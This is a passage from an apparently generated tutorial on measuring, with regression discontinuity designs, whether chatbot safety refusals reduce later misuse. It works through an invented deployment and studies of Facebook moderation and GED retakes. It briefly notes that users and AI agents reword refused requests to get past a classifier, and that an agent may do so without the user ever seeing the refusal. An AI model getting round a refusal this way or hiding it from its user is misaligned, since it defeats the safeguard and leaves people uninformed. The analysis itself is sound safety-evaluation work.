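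The analyst can also look for jumps at scores where the system does nothing new. Answered users should show no jump at 0.75, and refused users should show none at 0.85. Fitting straight lines over a wide range can produce a false jump, as it did in the wage data that Kolesár and Rothe used. When they fitted one line to all ages below 40 and another to all ages above, the lines were about 13% apart at 40, though men's wages do not jump at that age. When they used only ages within five years of 40, the gap shrank to less than 1%.

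Shadow deployment allows the most direct check. Because no intervention follows, the company has answered users on both sides of 0.80 and can see whether their later misuse jumps there. If the rate is 18% on both sides, the smoothness premise holds up well for answered users. If it is 18% just below and 15% just above, something other than refusal accounts for 3 of the 8 points. The company could subtract the shadow jump from the live one, leaving an effect of −5 points, provided the other difference stayed the same in both periods. Cattaneo and Titiunik credit this kind of two-period comparison to Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, who named it the difference-in-discontinuities design.

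The month of shadow scores that Cunningham and colleagues collected would suit such a check if Anthropic can link each score to what the user did next. The live system would have to use the same classifier and cutoff and score exchanges at the same point. The check would also have to account for any older safeguard that kept refusing prompts during the shadow period, since some users counted as answered would have been refused. Because the new cutoff had no consequences that month, users had no reason to stay below it, and they may behave differently once crossing it leads to a refusal.

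## Imperfect adherence: when the cutoff only changes the odds of a refusal

The estimate of −8 points relied on the chatbot refusing every first attempt that scores 0.80 or more and answering all the others. Deployed systems follow their cutoffs less closely. Below the cutoff, the model refuses some requests on its own, and a classifier for another subject may block others. Above the cutoff, a second-stage classifier may clear a prompt the first one flagged, or the user may belong to a verified group whose requests are allowed. Anthropic, for instance, plans "trusted access pathways" for professional biologists.

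Suppose the invented chatbot refuses 20% of first attempts just below 0.80 and 85% just above it, and later misuse falls from 18.0% to 12.8%. The 5.2-point fall is the crossing effect, which is the jump in later misuse at the cutoff regardless of which response each user received. The 65-point rise in refusals is the first stage, and the design is fuzzy because that rise is less than 100 points.

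The crossing effect understates the effect of a refusal on users who are refused because of the cutoff, since 35% of users near the cutoff get the same response on either side. Dividing −5.2 by 0.65 brings the estimate back to −8 points. But that estimate applies only to users whose response depends on the cutoff, and it requires two more assumptions.

### Which users the cutoff affects

Users near the 0.80 cutoff fall into groups based on how the system would respond to their prompt on each side of it. Compliers get an answer if their prompt scores just below the cutoff and a refusal if it scores just above. The name comes from medical trials, where compliers are patients who take the treatment they are assigned. Here, the system complies with the cutoff rule, whether or not the user is cooperative.

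Always-refused users get a refusal on both sides, usually because the model would turn them down anyway. Never-refused users get an answer on both sides, perhaps because they hold verified accounts. Defiers would get a refusal just below the cutoff and an answer just above it. If there are no defiers, the invented deployment could look like this:

| Group | Share of users near 0.80 | Response just below | Response just above | Later misuse just below | Later misuse just above |
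|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 65% | Answer | Refusal | 20% | 12% |
| Always-refused | 20% | Refusal | Refusal | 19% | 19% |
| Never-refused | 15% | Answer | Answer | 8% | 8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 20% refused | 85% refused | 18.0% | 12.8% |

The log has no label for compliers, but the company can work out most of the table. Everyone who gets a refusal just below the cutoff is always-refused, and everyone who gets an answer just above it is never-refused. The company can therefore observe these two groups' shares and misuse rates, and subtract them from the totals to get the compliers' rates.

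### Dividing one jump by the other

Write p for the compliers' share, and M(0) and M(1) for their later misuse after an answer and after a refusal. The other users contribute the same amount, R, to the average on both sides. The crossing effect is then

(R + p × M(1)) − (R + p × M(0)) = p × (M(1) − M(0))

The refusal rate also rises by p at the cutoff, because only the compliers' responses change there. Dividing the crossing effect by the first stage leaves the effect of a refusal on compliers:

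M(1) − M(0) = (12.8 − 18.0) / (0.85 − 0.20) = −5.2 / 0.65 = −8.0 points

Two simpler comparisons underestimate how much refusals reduce misuse. The first ignores the cutoff and compares all refused users near 0.80 with all answered users near 0.80. With equal numbers of users on each side of the cutoff, their misuse rates would be 14.7% and 16.2%, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. The second drops every case in which the system did not follow the cutoff rule. It compares refused users above the cutoff (13.65%) with answered users below it (17.75%), a difference of 4.1 points. In both comparisons, the never-refused users, who seldom misuse the system, appear only in the answered group and make answering look safer than it is.

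*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) illustrates the calculation by reanalysing Ser Pilo Paga, a Colombian programme that paid university tuition for students with high exam marks whose households fell below a cutoff on a wealth index. The data cover 23,132 students with high enough marks. About 62% of those who barely qualified received the money, and none of those who barely missed out did. Enrolment in higher education rose from about 50% to 77% at the cutoff. Dividing the unrounded jump in enrolment, 0.269, by the first-stage jump in scholarship receipt, 0.625, gives an effect of 43 percentage points for compliers.

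Those two jumps were estimated with different bandwidths. The guide recommends a single bandwidth for estimating the ratio, so that both jumps describe the same students. Using a single bandwidth in the scholarship data barely changed the ratio, from 0.430 to 0.434.

Dividing by the first stage also increases the standard error. After eight months of data from the invented deployment, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the effect of crossing the cutoff and about 2.4 points for the effect on compliers. The ordinary confidence interval for compliers runs from −12.8 to −3.2. The company would need about 21 months of data to match the precision it had when every score above 0.80 led to a refusal.

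### Monotonicity

The first added assumption, monotonicity, is that crossing the cutoff never makes a refusal less likely for anyone, so there are no defiers. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) explains this in terms of moving the cutoff. If the chatbot answers a prompt when the cutoff is 0.80, it must also answer that prompt when the cutoff is 0.85, and if it refuses a prompt at 0.80, it must also refuse it at 0.75.

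A single classifier that only adds refusals easily satisfies the condition that crossing the cutoff never turns a refusal into an answer, but a system with a fallback model may not. If a request that the main model would refuse by itself scores just below the cutoff, the main model receives it and refuses. If the same request scores just above, the system sends it to a weaker model, which may have different training and may answer.

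A small share of defiers biases the estimate only to a limited extent. Suppose 70% of users are compliers and 5% are defiers, so the first stage is 65 points. If a refusal lowers later misuse by 8 points among compliers and by 20 among defiers, misuse falls at the cutoff by 0.70 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 4.6 points, and the ratio is −7.1 rather than the compliers' −8. If refusals had the same effect on both groups, the ratio would equal that effect.

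*Identification and Estimation in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs with Covariates* (2026) also allows for defiers, as long as no compliers share their background characteristics. For example, if the weaker model were more permissive on only one subject, and crossing the cutoff never added a refusal there, the analyst could estimate the effect for that subject separately.

An AI company can check monotonicity much more directly than a hospital can, because it can rerun a logged prompt with the cutoff set on either side of the prompt's score and record both responses. A hospital cannot find out what a patient would have done under a different rule. The company would have to use the same models, classifier, account permissions and conversation history. It would also have to repeat each run, because a model may refuse a borderline request one time and answer it the next.

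If the responses proved stable, the company would know which users are compliers. It could then drop everyone else and analyse the compliers as a sharp design, comparing 20% with 12% directly. In the invented deployment, this would cut the standard error from 2.4 points to about 2.0.

### Exclusion

The second premise, which economists call the exclusion restriction, is that crossing the cutoff affects later misuse only through the refusal. The medical guide explains that in the HIV study, which compared patients on either side of 350 CD4 cells, a count below 350 must affect whether patients stay in care only by leading them to start treatment. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that the smoothness assumptions imply exclusion when the analyst estimates the jump at the cutoff itself. Exclusion is therefore a stricter version of the earlier premise that nothing else changes at 0.80.

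Exclusion is the harder premise for a safety system to meet, because companies often attach several consequences to one flag. Crossing the cutoff might also put a mark on the account, show a notice, or move the rest of the conversation to a weaker model. If this happens to users who still get an answer, the never-refused users no longer have the same experience on both sides of the cutoff.

Suppose everyone above 0.80 sees a notice that the system has flagged their prompt, and the notice alone lowers later misuse by 2 points. Refusals then account for only 3.2 points of the 5.2-point drop, and the true effect on compliers is −3.2 / 0.65, or −4.9 points. The ratio would still be −8 points. The error is 3.1 points rather than 2 because the calculation also divides the notice's effect by 0.65.

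Developers decide separately whether to intervene and whether to tell the user. For example, the Fable 5 safeguard that Anthropic first meant to keep hidden, which Willison reported, came with no notice. The effects of a fallback can also last. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger another fallback while the flagged request is still in the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers also check files and search results, so a user may see a notice about material they never typed, and may react differently from someone who knows exactly why they were flagged.

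The easiest remedy is to widen the definition of the treatment. If the flag, the notice and the weaker model always arrive together, the company can estimate the effect of the whole package rather than of the refusal alone. It then has to record the package correctly. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, when a developer has set up fallbacks, the API retries a blocked request on the next model and reports a refusal only if every model in the chain refuses. An analyst who relied on that report would count flagged requests that a weaker model answered as untreated. If 25 of the 85 percentage points above the cutoff were fallbacks of this kind, the first stage would appear to be 0.40 and the estimate would grow to −13 points. The API response marks each switch between models, so the company can log these fallbacks.

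Exempt accounts offer a partial test of whether the notice itself affects later misuse. Suppose the system flags verified researchers who score above 0.80 and shows them the notice, but does not refuse their requests. Crossing the cutoff then has no effect on their refusals, so any jump in their later misuse must come from something else. A 2-point drop would suggest that the notice reduces misuse. But verified researchers may care less about the notice than anonymous users do, so finding no jump among them would not completely rule out an effect on other users.

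### Partial answers and differently worded refusals

So far we have assumed that a user receives either an answer or a refusal, but newer models also give many responses in between. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects it gives a safe completion, which is general guidance without operational detail. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative.

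During training, one model scores each response for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary refusal training on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, keeping the rest of the training the same. The new method produced safer responses to dual-use prompts and about equally safe responses to malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were also more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale.

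For a cutoff study, this means that compliers just below 0.80 don't all get the same thing. Suppose 40 of the 65 points in the first stage come from users who would otherwise have received a full answer, and 25 from users who would have received a safe completion. If a refusal lowers later misuse by 11 points compared with a full answer and by 3.2 compared with a safe completion, the ratio is

(40 × −11 + 25 × −3.2) / 65 = −8.0 points

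The −8 is then an average of two quite different effects. If a company retrained its model to give more safe completions, the estimate would shrink, even if users reacted to each kind of response as before. Crossing the cutoff could also turn some full answers into safe completions without adding a refusal, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

Refusals take different forms. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate 3,840 chatbot responses while imagining that they had either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The responses ranged from flat refusals to full compliance, with explained refusals, redirections and vague partial answers in between. Partial answers provoked less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. The kind of response affected people's reactions far more than the imagined motive did.

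Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that the benefit of explaining a refusal depends on how often people see refusals. Their 599 participants each rated 18 responses. When two of the 18 were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. These refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, and none of the requests were dangerous.

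Neither study followed what people did next, and the malicious users in the first were role-playing. Someone annoyed by a flat refusal might give up on a harmful plan or pursue it elsewhere, and satisfaction ratings cannot show which. The studies still give good reason to record the wording of each refusal, because reactions to different wordings vary enough that effects on behaviour may vary too.

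Differences in wording can also bias the estimate through the always-refused users. Just below the cutoff, they get the model's own refusal, which may include a reason and a suggestion, while just above it they get the classifier's block, which may be one standard sentence. If the block left their later misuse 3 points higher than the model's refusal would have, it would add 0.6 points to the misuse rate above the cutoff and move the estimate for compliers about 0.9 points towards zero. A company could avoid this by using the same text for both refusals. It could also vary the text at random among users it is refusing anyway, to measure the effect of wording without giving anyone a dangerous answer.

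### Weak first stages

The ratio becomes unreliable when the cutoff barely changes the refusal rate. Suppose the model already refuses 75% of prompts just below 0.80, and the classifier raises this to 85% just above it, so the first stage is only 10 points. If a refusal still lowers misuse by 8 points among compliers, the crossing effect is −0.8 points. Small errors in either jump then produce a large error in the ratio.

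Analysts usually measure the strength of a first stage with an F-statistic, which here is the first stage divided by its standard error, squared. Economists usually require at least 10 for this kind of analysis, but *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* recommends at least 20 for regression discontinuity and advises reporting only the crossing effect when the first stage is weaker. The cautious chatbot would have an F-statistic of about 4 with one month of data and about 32 with eight months. Even with eight months, the standard error of the ratio would be around 15 points, so an F-statistic above 20 doesn't guarantee a useful estimate.

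When a system has more than one cutoff, the final one is the one to study, because an earlier one can cause the same problem. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated were then flagged. A study of the probe's cutoff would therefore have a first stage below 0.01, and probably far below it, since the exchanges that barely qualify for escalation are the mildest of those escalated. An effect of −8 points on compliers would then appear as a crossing effect of less than a tenth of a point.

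*Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Noack and Rothe, 2019) offers intervals that stay valid when the first stage is weak. Its approach resembles the older Anderson–Rubin test, which avoids dividing by the jump in refusals. The analyst proposes a value for the effect, subtracts it from the outcome of every user who got a refusal, and checks whether the adjusted outcome still jumps at the cutoff. In the original example, a proposed effect of −8 means adding 8 points for each refusal. The adjusted rate is 18.0 + 0.20 × 8 = 19.6% just below the cutoff and 12.8 + 0.85 × 8 = 19.6% just above, so the jump disappears. The interval consists of all the values that leave no detectable jump. With a weak first stage, it may be extremely wide because the data contain little information about the effect.

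### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West used a fuzzy design in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Their dataset contained 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US users wrote in English on Facebook between June and August 2022. Facebook used two score cutoffs. It hid a comment above the lower cutoff from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If the score was above the higher cutoff, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter.

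Adherence to the cutoff was imperfect on both sides. Facebook could remove a comment below the cutoff because other users reported it, and other automated systems exempted some comments above it. The study therefore divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the probability of hiding or deletion. The results apply to users whose comments Facebook hid or deleted because of the score, not to those whose comments it would have removed after a report anyway.

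The study tracked each user from their first comment near a cutoff, counting how many of their later comments Facebook hid or deleted and how much they posted. The table gives the estimated effects of deletion, with 95% intervals in brackets. First-time offenders received only the warning, while repeat offenders were also suspended for 24 hours.

| Days of follow-up | First-time offenders: later comments hidden or deleted | First-time offenders: comments and posts written | Repeat offenders: later comments hidden or deleted |
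|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) |
| 14 | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.155 (−0.281 to −0.029) |
| 21 | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.166 (−0.344 to 0.012) |
| 28 | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) |

Over the next seven days, first-time offenders just below the deletion cutoff had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted, and deletion cut that number by about half. They wrote an average of 13 comments and posts, and deletion cut that number by about a third. Part of the fall in rule-breaking must therefore come from people posting less. If rule-breaking had fallen only in proportion to posting, the drop would have been about 0.08. The larger drop suggests that people also changed what they wrote.

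The figures support a more cautious reading than Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West's conclusion that the effect on rule-breaking lasted while the effect on posting faded. Each row counts everything since the comment, and about 60% of the 28-day reduction in rule-breaking among first-time offenders had appeared after seven days, so the later weeks added much less than the first. The 28-day interval for posting is also wide enough to include the whole drop from the first week. The rows cover different groups, from 162,149 first-time offenders at seven days down to 60,175 at 28, so comparisons between them are rough.

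Hiding had no detectable effect. Among 723,278 first-time offenders, the estimated change in the number of later comments hidden or deleted over seven days was +0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. That rules out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one from deletion. The difference may come from the warning, which the study describes only for deletion, or from the people, since those near the lower hiding cutoff had written milder comments and may differ in other ways. Deletion also replaced hiding at the higher cutoff, so the estimated effect of deletion could be too small if hiding already restrained the people there.

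The study also looked at the threads containing the comments. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.95, from about 1.5 just below the cutoff. Leaving out the original author's later comments barely changed this (0.88). Longer threads showed no clear effect. Deleting a comment hides it from other people, so it can calm a conversation even if the comment's author learns nothing, whereas a refusal in a private chat has no other readers to affect.

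Reassuringly, the number of comments did not jump at either cutoff, and none of the study's 48 placebo estimates was statistically significant. Both checks compare everyone above a cutoff with everyone below it. This is the right comparison in a fuzzy design, because comparing deleted comments with surviving ones would bring back the selection bias the cutoff is meant to remove.

The Facebook result is good evidence that an automated intervention can change what people do next on the same platform. It is much less clear how well the result applies to chatbots. Facebook deleted comments that users had already posted publicly and sent them a warning, whereas a chatbot refusal denies users something they may still want.

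### When the crossing effect is the more useful number

A company deciding whether to keep its cutoff should look first at the crossing effect. The rule as it operates prevents 52 of every 1,000 users who score about 0.80 from sending another misuse request within 30 days. That figure reflects the exemptions, the model's own refusals and any notice or account flag, all of which will remain if the company keeps the rule. Estimating it requires only that users just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise alike, without assuming monotonicity or exclusion.

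The crossing effect can also be the right effect to estimate when people respond to the rule itself. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* gives the example of a cash benefit for households below an income limit. Some households may work less to qualify, so a government that wants to know the programme's effect has to count the effects of both eligibility and the money.

The effect on compliers is better than the crossing effect for comparing systems. If one chatbot refuses 85% of prompts above its cutoff and another refuses 50%, their crossing effects will differ even if users react to a refusal in the same way. The effect on compliers is also the starting point for asking whether refusals change behaviour at all.

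The −8-point estimate is a poor guide to what would happen if the company ended its exemptions, because applying it to everyone assumes that refusals affect the never-refused users as much as the compliers. In the invented deployment, only 8% of the never-refused users misuse the system later, so their rate could fall by 8 points only if all of those who misuse it stopped.

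## User retries: one person, several scores

The estimates so far assume each user has one score and one response. But a refused user can reword the request and send it again, and the classifier scores the new wording separately. One person's requests might score 0.86, 0.83 and 0.78 within ten minutes, with the first two refused and the third answered. The company has to choose which score to use when placing the person above or below the cutoff, and some choices make refusals appear to have an effect when they have none.

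### A false effect from retries

Suppose refusals have no effect on later misuse. In the invented deployment, 1,000 users make a first attempt that scores just above 0.80. Half are persistent users, of whom 30% will misuse the system later, and half are casual users, of whom 10% will. Another 1,000 users with the same mix score just below 0.80 on their first attempt. The rate of later misuse, not counting retries, is 20% in both groups.

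After the refusal, 400 of the persistent users retry, score just below the cutoff and get an answer. If the company sorts users by their last attempt, these 400 change sides. Only 100 persistent and 500 casual users remain above the cutoff, so later misuse there is

(100 × 0.30 + 500 × 0.10) / 600 = 13.3%

Below the cutoff there are now 900 persistent and 500 casual users:

(900 × 0.30 + 500 × 0.10) / 1,400 = 22.9%

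The company would conclude that a refusal lowers later misuse by 9.5 percentage points. That false effect is larger than the 8-point effect in the earlier examples.

| Score used | Later misuse just above 0.80 | Later misuse just below 0.80 | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 20.0% of 1,000 users | 20.0% of 1,000 users | 0 |
| Every attempt | 20.0% of 1,000 attempts | 22.9% of 1,400 attempts | −2.9 points |
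| Last attempt | 13.3% of 600 users | 22.9% of 1,400 users | −9.5 points |
| Lowest attempt | 13.3% of 600 users | 22.9% of 1,400 users | −9.5 points |

The score of a user's last attempt is misleading because a refusal partly determines it. An answered user has no reason to retry, so their first score is also their last. A refused user can retry and may then score below the cutoff, and the more persistent users are the ones who retry. Narrowing the bandwidth does not help, since the retries in this example score very close to the cutoff.

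Using each user's lowest-scoring attempt gives the same result here as using their last. If users stop once they get an answer, the answered attempt is both their last and the only one below 0.80. The two rules differ only for users who never get an answer. Someone who scores 0.88, 0.81 and 0.90 has a last attempt far from the cutoff and a lowest attempt next to it. If 100 such users joined the group just above 0.80, later misuse there would rise to 15.7% and the false effect would shrink to −7.1 points. Hait's objection to using a conversation's highest score also applies to using the lowest, because an early refusal changes the later scores.

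An analyst can use every attempt if retry scores run smoothly through the cutoff, but not if refused users can game the score to land on the side they want. Using every attempt fails in the example because all 400 retries land just below the cutoff. If 200 landed just below it and 200 just above, each side would have 1,200 attempts with the same mix of users, and later misuse would be 21.7% on both. Using only each user's last attempt would still show a false effect of −4.2 points if the users refused a second time then gave up. An analyst who uses every attempt also has to cluster standard errors by user, because one person's attempts are not independent.

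Dropping everyone who retried also biases the estimate. It removes 400 persistent users from the refused group and none from the answered group. The later misuse rate is then 13.3% in the refused group and 20.0% in the answered group, a false effect of −6.7 points. Controlling for the number of retries has the same flaw, since retrying is a response to the refusal.

Using the first attempt's score avoids these problems because no refusal in the episode can have influenced it. Persistent and casual users therefore stay on the side of the cutoff where that score put them.

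### Where an episode begins and ends

People send chatbots many prompts, so the company has to define an episode before it can identify a user's first attempt. In the invented deployment, an episode starts with a user's first prompt on a task and lasts 24 hours, regardless of how the system responds. The company then counts later misuse over the next 30 days. If an episode instead ended when the user gave up or got an answer, a refusal could lengthen it, and the company would follow refused and answered users over different periods.

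The count of later misuse starts some time after the first attempt because retries are also misuse requests. If the company counted retries in the worked example, all 400 users who retried would count as later misusers. The rate would be 48% above the cutoff and 20% below it, so a refusal would seem to raise misuse by 28 percentage points. Refused users did make extra requests, but answered users didn't have to ask twice for what they wanted. A company that cares about retries can report them as a separate outcome.

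A refused user may also come back two days later and start a new episode. If the company treated this as another first attempt, refused users would contribute more cases than answered ones, so it is safer to use only each user's first episode in the study period. A user who opens a second account would still be counted twice. If 100 of the 400 retrying users did this, the company would count them as new users just below the cutoff, and even the first-attempt comparison would show a false effect of −0.9 points.

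Some users work up to a risky request. Their first prompt might score 0.30 and their fourth 0.81, and the first-attempt rule leaves them out of the comparison because 0.30 is far from the cutoff. The company could instead use each user's first prompt that scores 0.75 or more. All earlier prompts scored below 0.75, so none was refused at the 0.80 cutoff, and no earlier refusal could have influenced the chosen prompt. A rule like the Facebook study's, which took the first comment within 0.05 of a cutoff, would include a chatbot user's prompt at 0.82 even if an earlier one had been refused at 0.95.

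#### Clients that retry automatically

Some retries are automatic. A developer's program may resend any request that fails, and a few such programs can account for most of the attempts in a log. Suppose there are 1,000 users just above the cutoff and 1,000 just below, and 20 in each group are scripts. Above the cutoff, each script sends the same prompt 100 times and every other user sends one prompt once, so the scripts make 2,000 of the 2,980 attempts. Below the cutoff, the scripts get an answer the first time, so they make only 20 of the 1,000 attempts.

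Counting each client once solves most of this. The company may also want to analyse automated clients separately, because a refusal doesn't discourage a script. It may discourage the script's owner, especially if there is a charge for blocked requests. The company should identify automated clients using data from before the refusal, such as how fast they sent requests in the previous week. Identifying them by their rapid retries would remove scripts from the refused group but leave similar ones in the answered group.

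Retries are harder to classify when an AI agent is working for a person, because the agent may reword a refused request by itself. Its retries will look like a person's even if the person never learns of the refusal. Recording whether the user saw the refusal notice would help the company separate these cases.

### What a first refusal measures

When we sort users by first attempt, the 8-point fall in the invented deployment is the effect of a first refusal on users who can still retry. If 40% of the refused users get an answer before the episode ends, the 8 points combine the effect on people who never got what they asked for with the effect on people who got it a little late. The company still needs this figure to decide whether to keep the current cutoff, because people will go on retrying. It is less useful for predicting the effect of a stricter system that prevents retries from succeeding.

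An analyst might estimate the effect of being permanently denied an answer by treating final denial as the intervention and dividing as in the fuzzy design. Just above the cutoff, 60% of users never get an answer, and just below it everyone gets one. The ratio is then −8 / 0.60, or −13.3 points.

The division requires that a first refusal affect later misuse only by leading to final denial. This exclusion premise is doubtful, because it means that the 40% who got an answer on a retry behave as if the refusal had never happened. They might instead have learned that the company checks requests. If that lowered their later misuse by 5 points, the effect on users who were denied for good would be

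(−8 + 0.40 × 5) / 0.60 = −10 points

If the refusal annoyed them or taught them which wording to use next time, and so raised their later misuse by 5 points, the effect on the others would be −16.7 points. The ratio is −13.3 in each case.

#### Exam retakes

Studies of exams face the same choice of score, because people who fail can retake the exam. American adults who did not finish high school can earn an equivalent credential by passing the GED's four subject tests. Some studies found that passing substantially raised the earnings of white men. Heller reports that Jepsen, Mueser and Troske cast doubt on more than a decade of GED studies by showing that accounting for retakes was important. When they accounted for retakes among people tested in Missouri from 1995 to 2005, they found no evidence that barely passing improved work or long-run education outcomes.

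Heller (2025), in *High School Equivalency Credentialing and Post-Secondary Success*, used the first attempt at each subject as the running variable for 94,611 people who started the tests between 2016 and 2023. People who narrowly failed a subject were 75 to 85 percentage points more likely to retake it than people who narrowly passed. Because of these retakes, narrowly passing the first time raised the share who eventually earned the credential by only nearly 18 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 10 in the other subjects.

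With first stages this small, dividing by the jump in final credentials makes the estimates 5 to 15 times larger. Heller found no clear effect of passing a single subject on college enrolment or graduation, though an exploratory analysis of each person's weakest subject suggested that passing it might increase enrolment. Heller lists exclusion among the assumptions behind the division. That assumption could fail here too, because people who narrowly fail may receive encouragement, discounts or fee waivers for a retake, and the encouragement might affect their college plans directly.

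The GED also has higher cutoffs that mark a person as ready for college. People just below them were generally no more likely to retake the test than people just above, and the first score almost perfectly predicted who ended up with the label. Retakes therefore depend on what people lose by scoring below a cutoff. A chatbot refusal is more like failing the exam than missing the extra label, since the user leaves without what they came for. Retrying a prompt also takes seconds, while retaking the exam takes an appointment and usually some study. The GED figure of 75 to 85 points can't be carried over to chatbots, but the method can. Researchers should use the first score, report the effect of that score crossing the cutoff, and be wary of dividing by the final result.

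### Separating one refusal from the next

An analyst may want the effect of one refusal with no further refusals afterwards. Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein faced a similar problem in *The Value of School Facility Investments* (2010), which covers votes in California from 1987 to 2006. School districts there need voters' approval to borrow money for buildings, and a district that narrowly loses a vote often holds another and wins it. On average, districts that narrowly lost a vote eventually passed only about 0.4 fewer bonds than districts that narrowly won.

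The study estimates two effects of winning a bond vote. The total effect includes the effects of later votes, while the direct effect is what winning would do if the district passed no more bonds. Three years after a close vote, the total effect on capital spending was $1,121 per pupil and the estimated direct effect was $1,303. After six years, the total effect was −$360 and the direct effect was $381, although neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. By then, districts that lost the original vote had often passed a later bond and were spending the money.

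The usual fuzzy division would treat all bonds alike. But a bond passed four years after the original vote has had only two years to affect spending in year six. Cellini and colleagues therefore work forward one year at a time. Write T_k for the direct effect after k periods, I_k for the total effect, and π_h for the effect of the first approval on the chance of another approval h periods later. Then

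T_0 = I_0

T_1 = I_1 − π_1 × T_0

T_2 = I_2 − π_1 × T_1 − π_2 × T_0

and so on. Applied to refusals, this could work by the week. Suppose a first refusal lowers misuse by 6 points in the first week and by 4 points in the second, and refused users receive an average of 0.3 more refusals in the second week than answered users do. The direct effect in the second week is then

T_1 = −4 − 0.3 × (−6) = −2.2 points

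The other 1.8 points come from the later refusals. A refused user who keeps trying can receive more refusals, which makes the total effect larger than the direct one. In the school votes, by contrast, the total effect is smaller, because winning a vote makes a second win less likely in the next few years.

The calculation assumes that a second refusal has the same effect as a first one, and that this effect depends only on the time since the refusal. Both assumptions are doubtful for people who learn from each response. The estimates also become very imprecise after many periods, because each step carries over the errors from earlier ones. Cellini and colleagues offer a more precise alternative that puts a district's whole history of votes into a single regression. That regression controls for later votes, which the first result may have influenced, so it risks the same kind of bias as controlling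 for the number of retries.

The study's method for estimating the total effect transfers easily to retries. It treats every vote as a possible starting point, follows the district for six years, and clusters standard errors by district. A company could do the same with every attempt, provided that the distribution of retry scores is smooth at the cutoff. Judging by the histograms, the distribution of vote shares was smooth at its cutoff, perhaps because no school board can control a close election.

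#### Newer designs

Ruggieri (2023), in *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity*, a working paper revised in November 2026, calls the problem dynamic fuzziness, because each vote follows its cutoff exactly while later votes blur the comparison. Write Y(a, b) for a user's later misuse, where a is 1 if the system refuses the first attempt and b is 1 if it refuses a second. Let D(1) be the second response that the user would meet after a refusal, and D(0) the one after an answer, with 0 also covering users who make no second attempt. The jump at the first cutoff is

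E[Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0)) | X = c]

whereas the direct effect of one refusal is

E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | X = c]

Ruggieri adds two assumptions to get from the jump to the direct effect. The first, no anticipation, is that a later refusal cannot affect earlier behaviour, which is easy to accept for chatbots. The second, local common trends, is roughly that users near the cutoff who later receive different sequences of responses would otherwise have changed in the same way over time. An analyst can partly test this second assumption by comparing how those groups changed before the first attempt. It seems unlikely to hold between persistent and casual users, since someone in the middle of a harmful project may be about to send many more requests whatever the system does.

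The number of separate effects also doubles with each added period. Ruggieri limits this number by assuming that only part of the history matters. That assumption suits school districts because they vote rarely, but a user can make ten attempts in an hour.

Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, object that the school-bond method depends on effects being the same for everybody and fading at the same rate. They give up on isolating a single treatment and ask what would happen if the cutoff moved slightly. Their target is

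τ = (change in total misuse) / (change in total refusals)

for a very small change in the cutoff, counting everything that follows. With only one score per person, this equals the ordinary regression discontinuity effect. With repeated scores, it includes the retries.

In the invented deployment, about 100 first attempts a month score between 0.79 and 0.80. If the company lowered the cutoff to 0.79, the system would refuse them. Each of these refusals lowers the user's chance of later misuse by 8 percentage points, so about 8 fewer people would misuse the system later. If those users' retries led to 50 more refusals, the company would prevent 8 cases of misuse with 150 refusals, or 5.3 per 100 refusals. A company could weigh that figure against the annoyance each refusal causes.

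Ghosh and Wager show how to estimate τ from data collected at a single cutoff, without assuming that people react alike. The company would need each user's whole sequence of scores and outcomes. The method also assumes some random variation in each new score, given the user's history. A user who resends the same text gets the same score, so an analyst would have to treat exact repeats as part of one attempt. The estimate applies only to small changes in the cutoff, so the company could not use it to predict the effect of blocking all retries.

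### Refusals in public chat logs

The best evidence on what people do right after a chatbot refuses comes from Kireyev, who used the models' randomness instead of a score cutoff. The same prompt may get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. For example, one request for a cartoon storyline appears word for word in ten GPT-4 Turbo conversations, and the model refused it in nine of them. If chance alone decided which users got a refusal, the refusal must have caused any difference in what they did next.

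The study covers 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, taken from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public website for trying out models. It keeps prompts that OpenAI's moderation model rated as at least slightly risky, uses a language model to label whether the first response was a refusal, and checks whether the user sent another message in the same conversation.

Few prompts appear in identical form, so Kireyev also adjusts for content. A statistical model predicts e, the chance that the chatbot would refuse a given prompt, and m, the chance that the user would have continued after an answer. With Y equal to 1 if the user did continue, the effect on refused conversations is

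τ = [Σ_refused (Y − m) − Σ_answered (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m)] / (number refused)

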